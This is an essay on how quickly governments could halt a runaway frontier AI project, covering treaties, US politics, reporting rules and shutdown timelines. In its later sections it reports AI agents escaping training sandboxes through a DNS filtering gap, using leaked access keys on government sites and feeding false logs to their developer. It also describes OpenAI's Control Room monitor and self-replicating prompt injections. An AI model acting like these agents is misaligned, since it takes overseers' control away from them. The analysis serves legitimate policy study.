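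The Emotet takedown took a few days, but German investigators had needed almost two and a half years of preparation, starting in August 2018, to map the servers and find the people running them. Emotet returned in November 2021, ten months after the takedown. The eight governments had agreed from the start that Emotet was criminal and should end, and none of them earned money from it. An AI shutdown should be easier to plan because it would involve a few large, visible sites instead of hundreds of hidden servers, but the governments might disagree about whether to do it.

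Agreeing on a shared trigger beforehand would save some of this time. Oil-importing countries tried this in 1974, when they signed the treaty that created the International Energy Agency and agreed to share oil if supplies fell by 7%. They didn't use the sharing system in the 1979 oil crisis because governments preferred not to treat the shortage as the emergency they had planned for. A trigger for AI would be harder to measure than an oil shortage, but states could at least choose events that outsiders can confirm, such as a developer refusing entry to inspectors or a model's weights turning up on another company's servers.

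Each state would also want **proof that the others had complied**. Utilities can measure a site's power use, and satellites can detect heat from its cooling equipment, but a site could run a few hundred chips without much sign of either. Timed messages to the chips would not help much, because a chip that is switched off cannot respond. Governments would therefore need inspectors inside the buildings. They would also have to look for undeclared sites, since the public record covers less than half of the world's AI compute.

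The state with the smallest share may be the most tempted to hold out. Suppose it would gain *G* by keeping its site running, and thinks there is a probability *p* that the system will then cause it damage worth *D*. It will shut down willingly only if *pD* is greater than *G*. Holding out becomes more attractive to it as each of the other two states complies. Once both have, its 15% is all that remains of the project. This raises *G*, because the state now has the only running copy of a frontier system. It may also lower the state's estimate of *p*, because the system has fewer computers to work with.

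The other states can change this calculation by paying the last state for its losses or threatening to penalize it. The United States could threaten the UAE with a loss of chips, but could not threaten Horinger in the same way. Simultaneous action also helps, because no state can then decide after seeing that the others have shut down.

### Treaties that would require a shutdown

No treaty obliges a state to shut down a dangerous AI site. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention comes closest, but it only calls for members to assess whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or ban, and it lets them exclude national security activities.

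The strictest detailed proposal is a draft agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, published in November 2025. It would prohibit training runs that use more than 10^24 operations, an amount 100,000 H100s can perform in seven hours, and require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. The three-state project could not have legally started under this agreement, so no one would have needed to recognize an emergency in time to stop it.

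The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed in 2025, would let large training runs go ahead under supervision. An international network of AI safety institutes would audit models above a compute threshold and could pause development if the risk became unacceptable. This requires less of governments in normal times, but it depends on the auditors spotting the danger and on three states carrying out their decision.

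Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states can restrain each other without such an agreement. A state that saw a rival close to dominance through AI could sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by attacking data centers. That threat might deter states from seeking dominance. It would be less effective against the three-state project, because an attack on one site would leave the others running, and attacking all of them could start a war with several countries.

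Critics of an AI treaty doubt that states would let foreign inspectors see their most valuable technology, but some checks don't require that access. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years at the gates of a Soviet, and later Russian, missile factory, checking what came out without watching the production line. Inspectors at a data center could similarly measure the electricity going in and the traffic crossing the network boundary. Those measurements might be enough to confirm that a site was off, but they would not show what a running site was computing.

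Secret violations are a more serious problem. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and ran a huge secret weapons program for most of the next two decades. A frontier training site is much easier to find than a laboratory because it uses so much power. But the strictest limit in the California draft, 16 H100s, would be very hard to enforce against a government that wanted to cheat, because that many chips need only about 23 kilowatts.

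A state could also **leave an AI treaty openly**. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in October 2006, so other governments had almost four years to respond. A state that left an AI treaty with its data centers intact could restart them within hours. To get a longer warning, the members would have to remove or disable some of the chips, which would make the treaty much more expensive to join.

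## Would a government act against its own leading developer?

The government best placed to stop a frontier developer usually has the most to lose by doing so, because its armed forces use the company's models and its leaders count on the company to stay ahead of a rival state. But the US government restrained its leading developers twice in 2026. It took two of Anthropic's models off the market, and later, according to press reports, it got three companies to pause research on breaking encryption.

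### What Washington has already done

The export-control order kept Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's newest products, off the market for 18 days while the company was preparing to sell shares. Anthropic announced on June 12 that it had disabled the models, according to a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, and on June 30 that the government had relaxed the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

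The second case concerns encryption, which protects data with mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US code-breaking agency, that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on that mathematics. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause.

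VandeHei thought it unclear whether all of the companies did. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reports that two people told Reuters the companies had. Anthropic had reportedly been on hold since October, and Google's work nearly stopped in November. The NSA is also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and to demand a first look at important results. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules, or who would enforce them.

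Anthropic and OpenAI answered on December 5 in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). They confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography and reported them to the government. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to their models. They did not announce a pause, and cited cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more accommodating on a podcast the next day, saying the government was right to decide how such work is done and who sees it.

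If Reuters' sources are right, Washington can get several competing developers to stop the same work at about the same time, without a published order. But cryptography is an unusually easy case. Code-breaking is the NSA's field, so the agency had experts who could judge the results. The companies could also keep selling and training their models. And the government wanted to keep dangerous knowledge from spreading, which is a different problem from an AI system that nobody controls.

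VandeHei also writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, but he doesn't name the models or his sources. If he is right, officials restrain developers more often than the public record shows.

### President Trump's position from September to November

On September 14, President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). Two weeks later he hosted the main US developers at the White House. Six companies signed an AI safety accord that relies on internal controls and independent audits. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments, and a headline called it "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*),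 but a company could abandon it without breaking any law.

On October 4 Trump announced a federal task force, the "Super Intelligence Force," under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the NSA. In early November Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation," according to Bloomberg.

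These statements are more consistent than they look, because Trump has objected throughout to standing rules but much less to acting himself. In the same posts where he called AI risk a hoax, he took credit for stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. A president with this view could halt a project within hours or dismiss the warning as another hoax, and a developer could not tell from the accord which to expect.

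The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Subpoenas can produce documents that officials would need to judge a project, but this kind of investigation takes months.

Some developers want binding limits. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Altman and Elon Musk called for more government oversight in September, and Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." Their support makes legislation easier to pass, but it is weaker evidence that any of them would accept an order aimed at one company while its competitors carried on. Anthropic obeyed the June order but argued against it.

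### Would stopping hand the lead to a rival?

Trump's main argument against limits is that they would help China. How much a halt would help depends on its length. If a developer stops for *T* days while a rival *L* days behind keeps working, the developer loses *T*/*L* of its lead. One of Reuters' sources said some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. On that estimate, a halt that stopped all of a developer's progress would use up a fifth of its lead if it lasted 18 days, like the one in June, and two-thirds if it lasted two months.

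Even in a close race, a government could therefore tolerate a short halt to find out what went wrong, but it could not tolerate an open-ended one for long. Officials would get approval for a halt more easily if they could promise an end date, but they could not honestly promise one if the fault might take months to find.

Rivalry can also be a reason to act. VandeHei reports that the case for a pause rested partly on US intelligence officials' fear that China might steal the developers' cryptography work. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies would do the same research: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." This is a good objection to suppressing a discovery, but a much weaker one to switching off a system that has escaped control, since leaving that system running would not protect anyone from a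 Chinese system.

The harder case is a developer that still controls its system, refuses to slow down and is ahead. A government might then see the project as a weapon it cannot give up. Beijing would face the same temptation if a Chinese developer took the lead. For now Chinese developers are behind, so halting one would widen a gap that China has spent years trying to close.

### Growth and share prices

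Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares at $83 each on November 19, 2026, and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion by the end of the day, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). By December 4 the shares were about 45% above the offer price, which implies a value of around $2.2 trillion. If a shutdown order halved that, shareholders, including pension funds and ordinary savers, would lose more than a trillion dollars.

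The wider economy depends on AI too. The economist Jason Furman calculated in 2025 that investment in computing equipment and software was about 4% of the US economy but accounted for 92% of its growth in the first half of that year. He noted that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have produced some growth elsewhere. On the morning of Trump's September posts, the prospect of a slower buildout pushed stocks down.

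Closing one developer should do less damage than pausing the whole industry, because customers could move to its competitors, whose shares might even rise. The danger for officials is that investors might expect the government to close those competitors next.

Governments sometimes accept such losses. On December 2 the NSA urged a faster switch to new encryption, and the price of Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) says that officials and the companies issued coordinated statements three days later to calm people. But a fall in Bitcoin harms the US economy far less than an end to data center construction would.

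China has gone further. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi sold $4.4 billion of shares in New York, the Chinese internet regulator ordered app stores to remove its main app. By the time the shares left the exchange a year later, they had lost more than 80% of their value. But Beijing has since become more protective of its technology companies. In February 2025 Xi Jinping met company founders to show support for private business, including Jack Ma, whose share sale the government had stopped in 2020.

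### The state as a customer

The Pentagon signed contracts like Anthropic's with Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. With four suppliers, it can more easily do without one, but it still gave its staff 180 days to stop using Claude. In an emergency it might have an hour, and commanders would not know which of their systems would fail.

China's armed forces have a similar interest. Reuters reported in 2025 that a dozen Chinese military procurement notices that year had mentioned DeepSeek's models. In both countries, such dependence would most likely lead to an incomplete shutdown. An intelligence agency could agree that the public should lose access to a dangerous model and still ask to keep its own copy for urgent work. That might be acceptable if the model had only been giving users dangerous advice, but if it had been trying to escape, the agency's copy could try to escape too.

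### Campaign money and direct access

Leading the Future, a US campaign group opposed to strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic later gave $20 million to an opposing group. The industry seems to have gained less from its spending than it hoped. In the November 2026 midterms, its campaign groups did poorly and those favoring safety rules did well, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), though AI as an issue seems to have decided few races outside some local contests and ballot measures.

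Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. They can then hold hearings and demand documents, but a shutdown law would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

Public opinion gives politicians room to act. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of US adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, found the same year that 64% thought superhuman AI should be developed only once it was proven safe, or never. But respondents did not have to give up anything, and a manager whose company cannot work because its AI tools are offline may feel differently about a pause.

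Lobbying can also protect a national company in countries where campaign money matters less. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. France wanted to protect Mistral, a Paris developer that a former French digital minister was advising. The final Act still included binding rules.

During an emergency, campaign spending would probably matter less than who can reach the president. Trump called Nvidia's Jensen Huang during a live interview on the day of the "hoax" posts, and the two agreed that people were too alarmed about AI. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) lists "tech titans competing for his ear" among the reasons for Trump's enthusiasm. A developer facing a shutdown could make its case to the president before most of the government's experts had read the evidence.

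### Who knows the facts and who gets the blame

VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the staff and technical skill to test the best models. Even the NSA learned of the new weaknesses in encryption from the companies, which had good reason to report them because they could expect help and did not risk losing their main business. A developer whose own system had escaped would have less reason to report it, because the report would be evidence for shutting the developer down.

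An official who acts on uncertain evidence also risks being wrong in public. In 1976, after a new strain of swine flu killed a soldier in New Jersey, President Ford backed a plan to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people received the vaccine, some of them developed a rare nerve disease, and the epidemic never came. David Sencer, the head of the Center for Disease Control, lost his job, though the same decision would probably have won him praise if the epidemic had come.

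A successful AI shutdown might look exactly like a false alarm, because the disaster would not have happened. Officials faced a milder version of this problem with the encryption warnings. Caputo and colleagues reported that mixed messages left even security experts unsure how serious the threat was, and a US official assured people that they did not need to hoard food.

Officials in authoritarian states are more likely to fear their superiors than voters. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built a computer system that let hospitals report dangerous infections directly to Beijing. According to a 2020 investigation by *The New York Times*, local health officials in Wuhan kept early cases of COVID-19 out of this system in December 2019. Police also reprimanded a doctor who had warned his colleagues. Once the national leadership decided to act, it closed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people,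 with eight hours' notice. An AI emergency in China could follow the same course, with weeks of concealment before a very fast shutdown.

### How the United States grounded the Boeing 737 MAX

In a comparable case from aviation, the manufacturer's home government had clear legal authority to act and still hesitated. On March 10, 2019, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing all 157 people on board. Another had crashed in Indonesia less than five months earlier, killing 189. China grounded the aircraft on March 11, and Britain, the European Union and many others did so the next day.

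The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the plane, said on March 12 that its review showed "no systemic performance issues." Boeing's chief executive called Trump that day to argue that the plane was safe. Canada grounded the plane on March 13, and the United States did the same a few hours later, citing new satellite data and evidence from the wreckage that linked the two crashes.

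The FAA knew more about the plane than any other regulator, but much of what it knew came from Boeing, whose employees did part of the certification work on the agency's behalf. Boeing later agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had misled the FAA about the flight-control software involved in both crashes. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing developed the fix.

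In the FAA's defense, it said it was waiting for data, and when the data came, it grounded the best-selling plane of the country's largest exporter for 20 months. China, which acted sooner, also had an interest in grounding the plane, because it was in a trade dispute with the United States and was developing a competing airliner.

Foreign governments could protect their own people by closing their airspace, which also left the FAA looking isolated. With AI, they could put similar pressure on Washington by banning a model, but a system running in Texas could still reach them over the internet. Officials would also have much less evidence than two similar crashes provided, and a delay of two or three days could matter far more.

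### Deciding before the emergency

One remedy is to agree in advance on what will trigger intervention, before anyone knows which company will be affected. US banking law has worked this way since 1991. In the 1980s regulators had let insolvent savings banks stay open, which increased the eventual losses, so Congress required regulators to take over a bank, or justify another course, within 90 days of its capital falling to 2% of its assets.

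The rule works only if it measures the right thing. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalized when its customers tried to withdraw $42 billion on March 9, 2023. Regulators closed it the next day using their general powers. An AI law would likewise need to allow regulators discretion alongside its fixed triggers. Outsiders should be able to confirm the event that sets off a trigger, as with a trigger shared between states, because a developer can influence its own test scores. The Hugging Face breach would have met that condition.

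A trigger can also make people behave worse as they approach it. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7% fall. Investors rushed to sell before the markets closed, the rule took effect twice in four days, and regulators dropped it. A developer that expected a shutdown once its model reached a certain level of capability might hurry to finish training, or stop running the tests that would show the model had reached that level.

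Someone still has to enforce the rule against a powerful offender. Germany insisted that countries using the euro keep their budget deficits below 3% of GDP. When Germany and France broke the limit, European finance ministers voted in November 2003 to suspend the procedure that could have led to fines.

**An independent agency** could make the decision with less fear of the president or the company. Its members would need fixed terms, their own technical staff and the right to inspect developers without the White House's permission. But independence from the president is fragile in the United States. In March 2025 Trump removed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, without citing any of the grounds the law required, and the Supreme Court let the removal stand while it considered the case. An agency could also come to depend on developers for information and future jobs, as critics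 said of the FAA and Boeing. China has no regulator independent of the Communist Party. The closest equivalent would be a central team that received reports directly from developers' engineers, but the Wuhan case shows how local officials can interfere with such reports.

**A legal duty to act** would let others sue officials who did nothing, but lawsuits are too slow to stop a runaway project. In 2007 the Supreme Court told the Environmental Protection Agency to decide properly whether greenhouse gases endangered the public, and the agency took more than two and a half years to do so.

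A better version would make the shutdown automatic once the trigger was met, unless a named official signed a public waiver. That official would then take a visible risk by letting the system run, which might offset some of the fear of a false alarm. But waivers could become routine. A 1995 law required the US government to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem, but from 1999 to 2017 presidents of both parties put off the move by signing a waiver every six months. An AI law could require more senior approval for each renewal, or make a waiver expire after a few days unless an outside panel agreed that the system was safe to run.

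## How fast could a government stop a runaway project?

A developer can stop its own model in less than an hour. A government needs longer, because it must first learn of the danger, decide to act and issue an order. With a cooperative developer, that could take between two days and three weeks. If the developer hid the problem and then fought the order in court, it could take from about a week to ten months.

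### What developers must report, and when

No general federal law requires an American developer to tell officials that it has lost control of a model. The reporting deadlines come from two states and from Europe.

| Rule | Status | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
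| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, but OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious security breach such as the escape of a model's weights, 10 days for a death |

Under California's law, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around its controls can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer could decide that a brief escape from a training environment fit neither definition and not report it.

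The deadlines also depend on the developer noticing the problem. In Colgan and colleagues' scenario, the AI system feeds false logs to the company running it, so the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong for weeks. A 24-hour deadline would not help during those weeks if it started only once the company noticed the problem.

### How officials heard about the incidents of 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own using software tools, got around the restrictions on a website for Australian Medicare statistics. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that Australian authorities heard about it in September. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached individual patients' records.

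On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that over the summer its agents had also gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. Some had used access keys they found online to collect data, all of it public. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the company warned the agencies involved. Transluce, a group that evaluates AI systems, separately reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and the department found no sign of any effect.

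Anthropic found three escapes by reviewing more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs. Two of the affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. A government that relies on victims to complain could therefore take a long time to learn of an escape.

An honest developer can also misjudge its own models. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, had access to internal data when it reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Officials who rely on a company to report when it crosses a threshold may therefore find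 out late.

RAND, a US research organization, had warned about this dependence a year earlier in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025). The paper found that detection relied on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. It also noted that a model may behave differently when developers are testing it. It recommended that governments consider mandatory reporting, set up protected channels for employees to raise concerns, and track compute. California has since adopted versions of the first two.

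### Deciding who is behind an attack

Somani and colleagues also found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Officials who received a report would still have to decide whether it described an emergency, and a government reluctant to act against its own leading developer could easily delay.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour RAND exercise that tested how people might make this decision. Participants played members of the US National Security Council responding to a massive cyberattack from an unknown source. About a week later in the game, the organizers told them that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack and were spreading through computer networks worldwide.

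The participants wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Some of these responses were incompatible, so acting before they knew the source could have made things worse. They also pointed out that most people who could analyze an AI system work for private companies, and that the government would need information from the owners of the affected networks. They wanted a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, and said the United States had not done the thinking needed to write one.

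The week that attribution took in the game was scripted, not measured, but it is a reasonable guess for an attack that no developer has admitted to. In the script, the government also eventually got a definite answer, which might not happen if the system was hiding evidence of its involvement.

China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The listing should help officials decide which procedures apply, but they would still have to recognize the incident. In September 2026 President Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information on AI dangers, Condon reported. That could save time if one government discovers a problem in the other's country.

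### How regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank in two days

Officials can act quickly when they have a procedure ready. On the afternoon of Wednesday, March 8, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on investments it had sold. Customers rushed to withdraw their money on Thursday, and by the close of business the bank's cash balance was about $958 million below zero. California's banking regulator took possession of the bank on Friday morning and appointed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) as receiver, putting it in charge of the bank's property and accounts. Regulators usually wait until a bank closes for the weekend, but they expected customers to try to withdraw another $100 billion that day.

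On Sunday the government promised that all depositors would get their money, and on Monday the bank's customers could use their accounts again. The FDIC offered the staff 45 days' work at one and a half times their normal pay, which gave them a reason to keep the bank running.

| What the bank regulators had | What officials would have against a frontier developer |
|---|---|
| A cash balance that they could check overnight | No agreed measure of whether a system is out of control |
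| A state law that let them close an insolvent bank without first going to court | No federal law that makes a dangerous AI system grounds for closure |
| An agency that had handled more than 500 bank failures since 2008 | No agency that has ever taken over an AI data center |
| An insurance fund and a temporary bank to serve customers | No arrangement for moving customers to another model |
| A federal law that bars judges from restraining the receiver's work | Judges who can suspend an order within days |

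The last two rows of the table matter as much as the legal grounds. Closing the bank did relatively little harm to its customers, so officials had less reason to hesitate. The bank's owners could still sue but could not get a judge to stop the FDIC while the case went on.

The comparison makes the regulators look more effective than they were, because the bank had announced its own loss and everyone could see the run. When the bank failed, Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 unresolved criticisms of it, about three times as many as at similar banks. They had not forced the bank to fix the problems. A standing procedure let officials close the bank quickly once the crisis was obvious, but it did not make them act on earlier warnings.

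### OpenAI's failed automatic stop and its replacement

The best measurements of how long a willing developer takes to stop a model come from an incident at OpenAI on September 20, 2026. A research model working on a question in a restricted training environment found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand, TechSpot reported.

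OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. It announced the pause on September 25. ChatGPT and the service that sells OpenAI's models to other companies kept running, 北京商报 reported, and OpenAI decided to restart the affected training run from scratch. The company had already stopped some training for two weeks after its models hacked Hugging Face in July. When that pause ended in August, its largest planned reinforcement learning runs stayed on hold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

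In November OpenAI described a new system for stopping its research models. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that it connects every research job in which a model produces output, including the attempts at tasks used in training, and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets out the steps:

1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training.
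2. If it finds a serious problem, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks for the model to produce something, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

The delay can last up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. This design is sensible because an AI system that disabled Control Room would stop itself.

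OpenAI staff must also halt a job immediately if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. If an alert again took 15 minutes to arrive, the model would stop within about 46 minutes of its first suspicious action, compared with up to two hours and 48 minutes in September. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring needs about 20% as much compute as the jobs themselves.

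The difference in speed could determine whether a model escapes. A 100-gigabit network connection can carry about 440 gigabytes in 35 seconds, roughly a ninth of a two-trillion-parameter model's weights. In two and a half hours, it could carry 28 complete copies. A training environment should not have an open connection like that, but the September model found a way through the filtering.

Control Room gives the government no power of its own. Officials would have to persuade or order OpenAI to use it, and OpenAI's public services have separate controls.

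### Three cases from first warning to shutdown

These durations make it possible to estimate how long a government would take. The clock starts when the system first does something dangerous.

| Step | The developer cooperates | The developer resists in court | The developer has lost control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials learn of the danger | 1 to 15 days | 1 week to 3 months | 1 day to 3 months |
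| They decide to act | 1 to 3 days | 1 to 3 days | 1 to 3 days |
| They issue an order | Up to 1 day | Up to 1 day | Up to 1 day |
| Someone carries it out | 35 seconds to 2.5 hours | Minutes to 2 days | 35 seconds to 2 days at known sites |
| Total | 2 to 19 days | 8 days to 3 months, or about 10 months if a court suspends the order | 2 days to 3 months at known sites, with no known limit for other copies |

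The figures for how long a government would take to learn of the danger come from California's deadlines, RAND's scenario and the Australian case. Bank regulators and the Energy Department each took about a day to decide, and US aviation officials took three days after the second 737 MAX crash. An order can follow within hours if the law is clear. The two days for carrying out the order allow for a data center that keeps running on stored diesel.

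**A cooperative developer** would normally halt its own system long before the government knew about the incident, so the two to 19 days matter less than they seem to. Officials would then check that the system was off, look for copies and decide when it could restart. The danger is that a developer reports the incident but thinks it minor and keeps the system running, in which case officials would need the full time in the table to overrule it.

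**A developer that resists** is unlikely to volunteer evidence against itself, so officials might have to wait for an employee, a supplier or a victim to come forward. After that, the speed depends almost entirely on whether a judge leaves the government's order in force while the case continues. If so, a cloud provider could close the developer's access within minutes, or officials could wait for a site's fuel to run out. If a judge suspends the order, the government might wait as long as Anthropic waited for its appeal ruling against the Pentagon (200 days). The proposed FRONTIER Act would mostly prevent judges from intervening for the first 45 days, so it would help more in this case than in the others.

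The decision may also take longer than the estimated one to three days in this case, because officials might have only a leaked document to weigh against what the developer's own experts tell them.

A developer that has lost control of an AI system might report the problem within a day and give officials all the help it could. Officials could then shut down the known sites about as fast as they could with any cooperative developer. But the system could copy its weights elsewhere within minutes, long before any government had decided what to do, and controlling the known sites cannot stop copies running elsewhere.

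The system might be able to cause harm elsewhere without copying its weights. On September 25 OpenAI published research on self-replicating prompt injections, which are pieces of text that make an AI agent follow hidden instructions and repeat them in its own output. Other agents that read the output may do the same. OpenAI produced these only in simulations and saw no effect outside them, according to 北京商报. If one did spread, switching off the model that wrote it would not stop other companies' agents from passing it on.

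### How far a project could advance in that time

A delay of a few weeks matters more if AI is improving quickly. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing and staffing. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

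The main evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores. METR found that scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Help from AI may account for about 80% of the current speed-up, though METR is very unsure of this figure. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

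If progress continues at twice the old pace, a developer that keeps working while officials catch up gains two days of old-style progress for every day of delay. The pace might also keep rising. If it doubles again over the next year, the progress made during a delay of *T* years, measured in years at the old pace, is

(2 / ln 2) × (2^*T* − 1).

| Delay before the project stops | Progress at twice the old pace | Progress if the pace doubles again within a year |
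|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 4 days | 4 days |
| 19 days | 38 days | 39 days |
| 3 months | 6 months | 7 months |
| 10 months | 20 months | 27 months |

Further acceleration hardly changes the result if the developer cooperates, but it adds more than half a year of progress if the developer keeps working through a long court case. By the time judges ruled, the developer would have long since replaced the model described in the evidence.

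These estimates could be well off. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the scores, and was 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Tasks with clear right answers may also overstate how much better models are at messier work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping its competitors.

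Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She calls the extrapolation naive, and one year of uncertain data is a weak basis for it. Even if it is wrong, a developer can now make more progress within a 15-day reporting deadline than it could before.

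### What remains if copies have spread worldwide

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. If the system is still confined to several large sites, the incident belongs to the first group, because a government could regain control by shutting them down. Once copies are running worldwide, a government has to consider measures that would affect everyone's computers.

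*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), another RAND study, examined three measures that one country could in principle take alone and at short notice. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), none is reliable and each could do enormous harm.

**An electromagnetic pulse** from a nuclear weapon exploded high above the Earth could damage electronics over a wide area, though shielded computers might survive. It could also destroy much of the power grid that hospitals and water supplies depend on. Other nuclear states could mistake the explosion for the start of a war.

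**Shutting down the internet** would mean interfering with the protocols that networks use to find routes to one another. A complete disconnection may be practically impossible because there are so many cables and alternative routes, according to 112.ua's *How to kill a rogue AI*, which summarizes an article about Vermeer's work. A shutdown would also cut off the people trying to coordinate the response.

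A specialized AI system could search for copies of the rogue system and disable them. It would have to spread through other people's computers as effectively as the rogue system, which might repurpose it. Its makers would also have to build and test it before the emergency, when few governments would want to admit to having one.

Participants in RAND's exercise asked for preparations that are less dramatic and more likely to work. They wanted secure communications and backup systems for critical infrastructure, so that the country could keep functioning while people searched for the copies.
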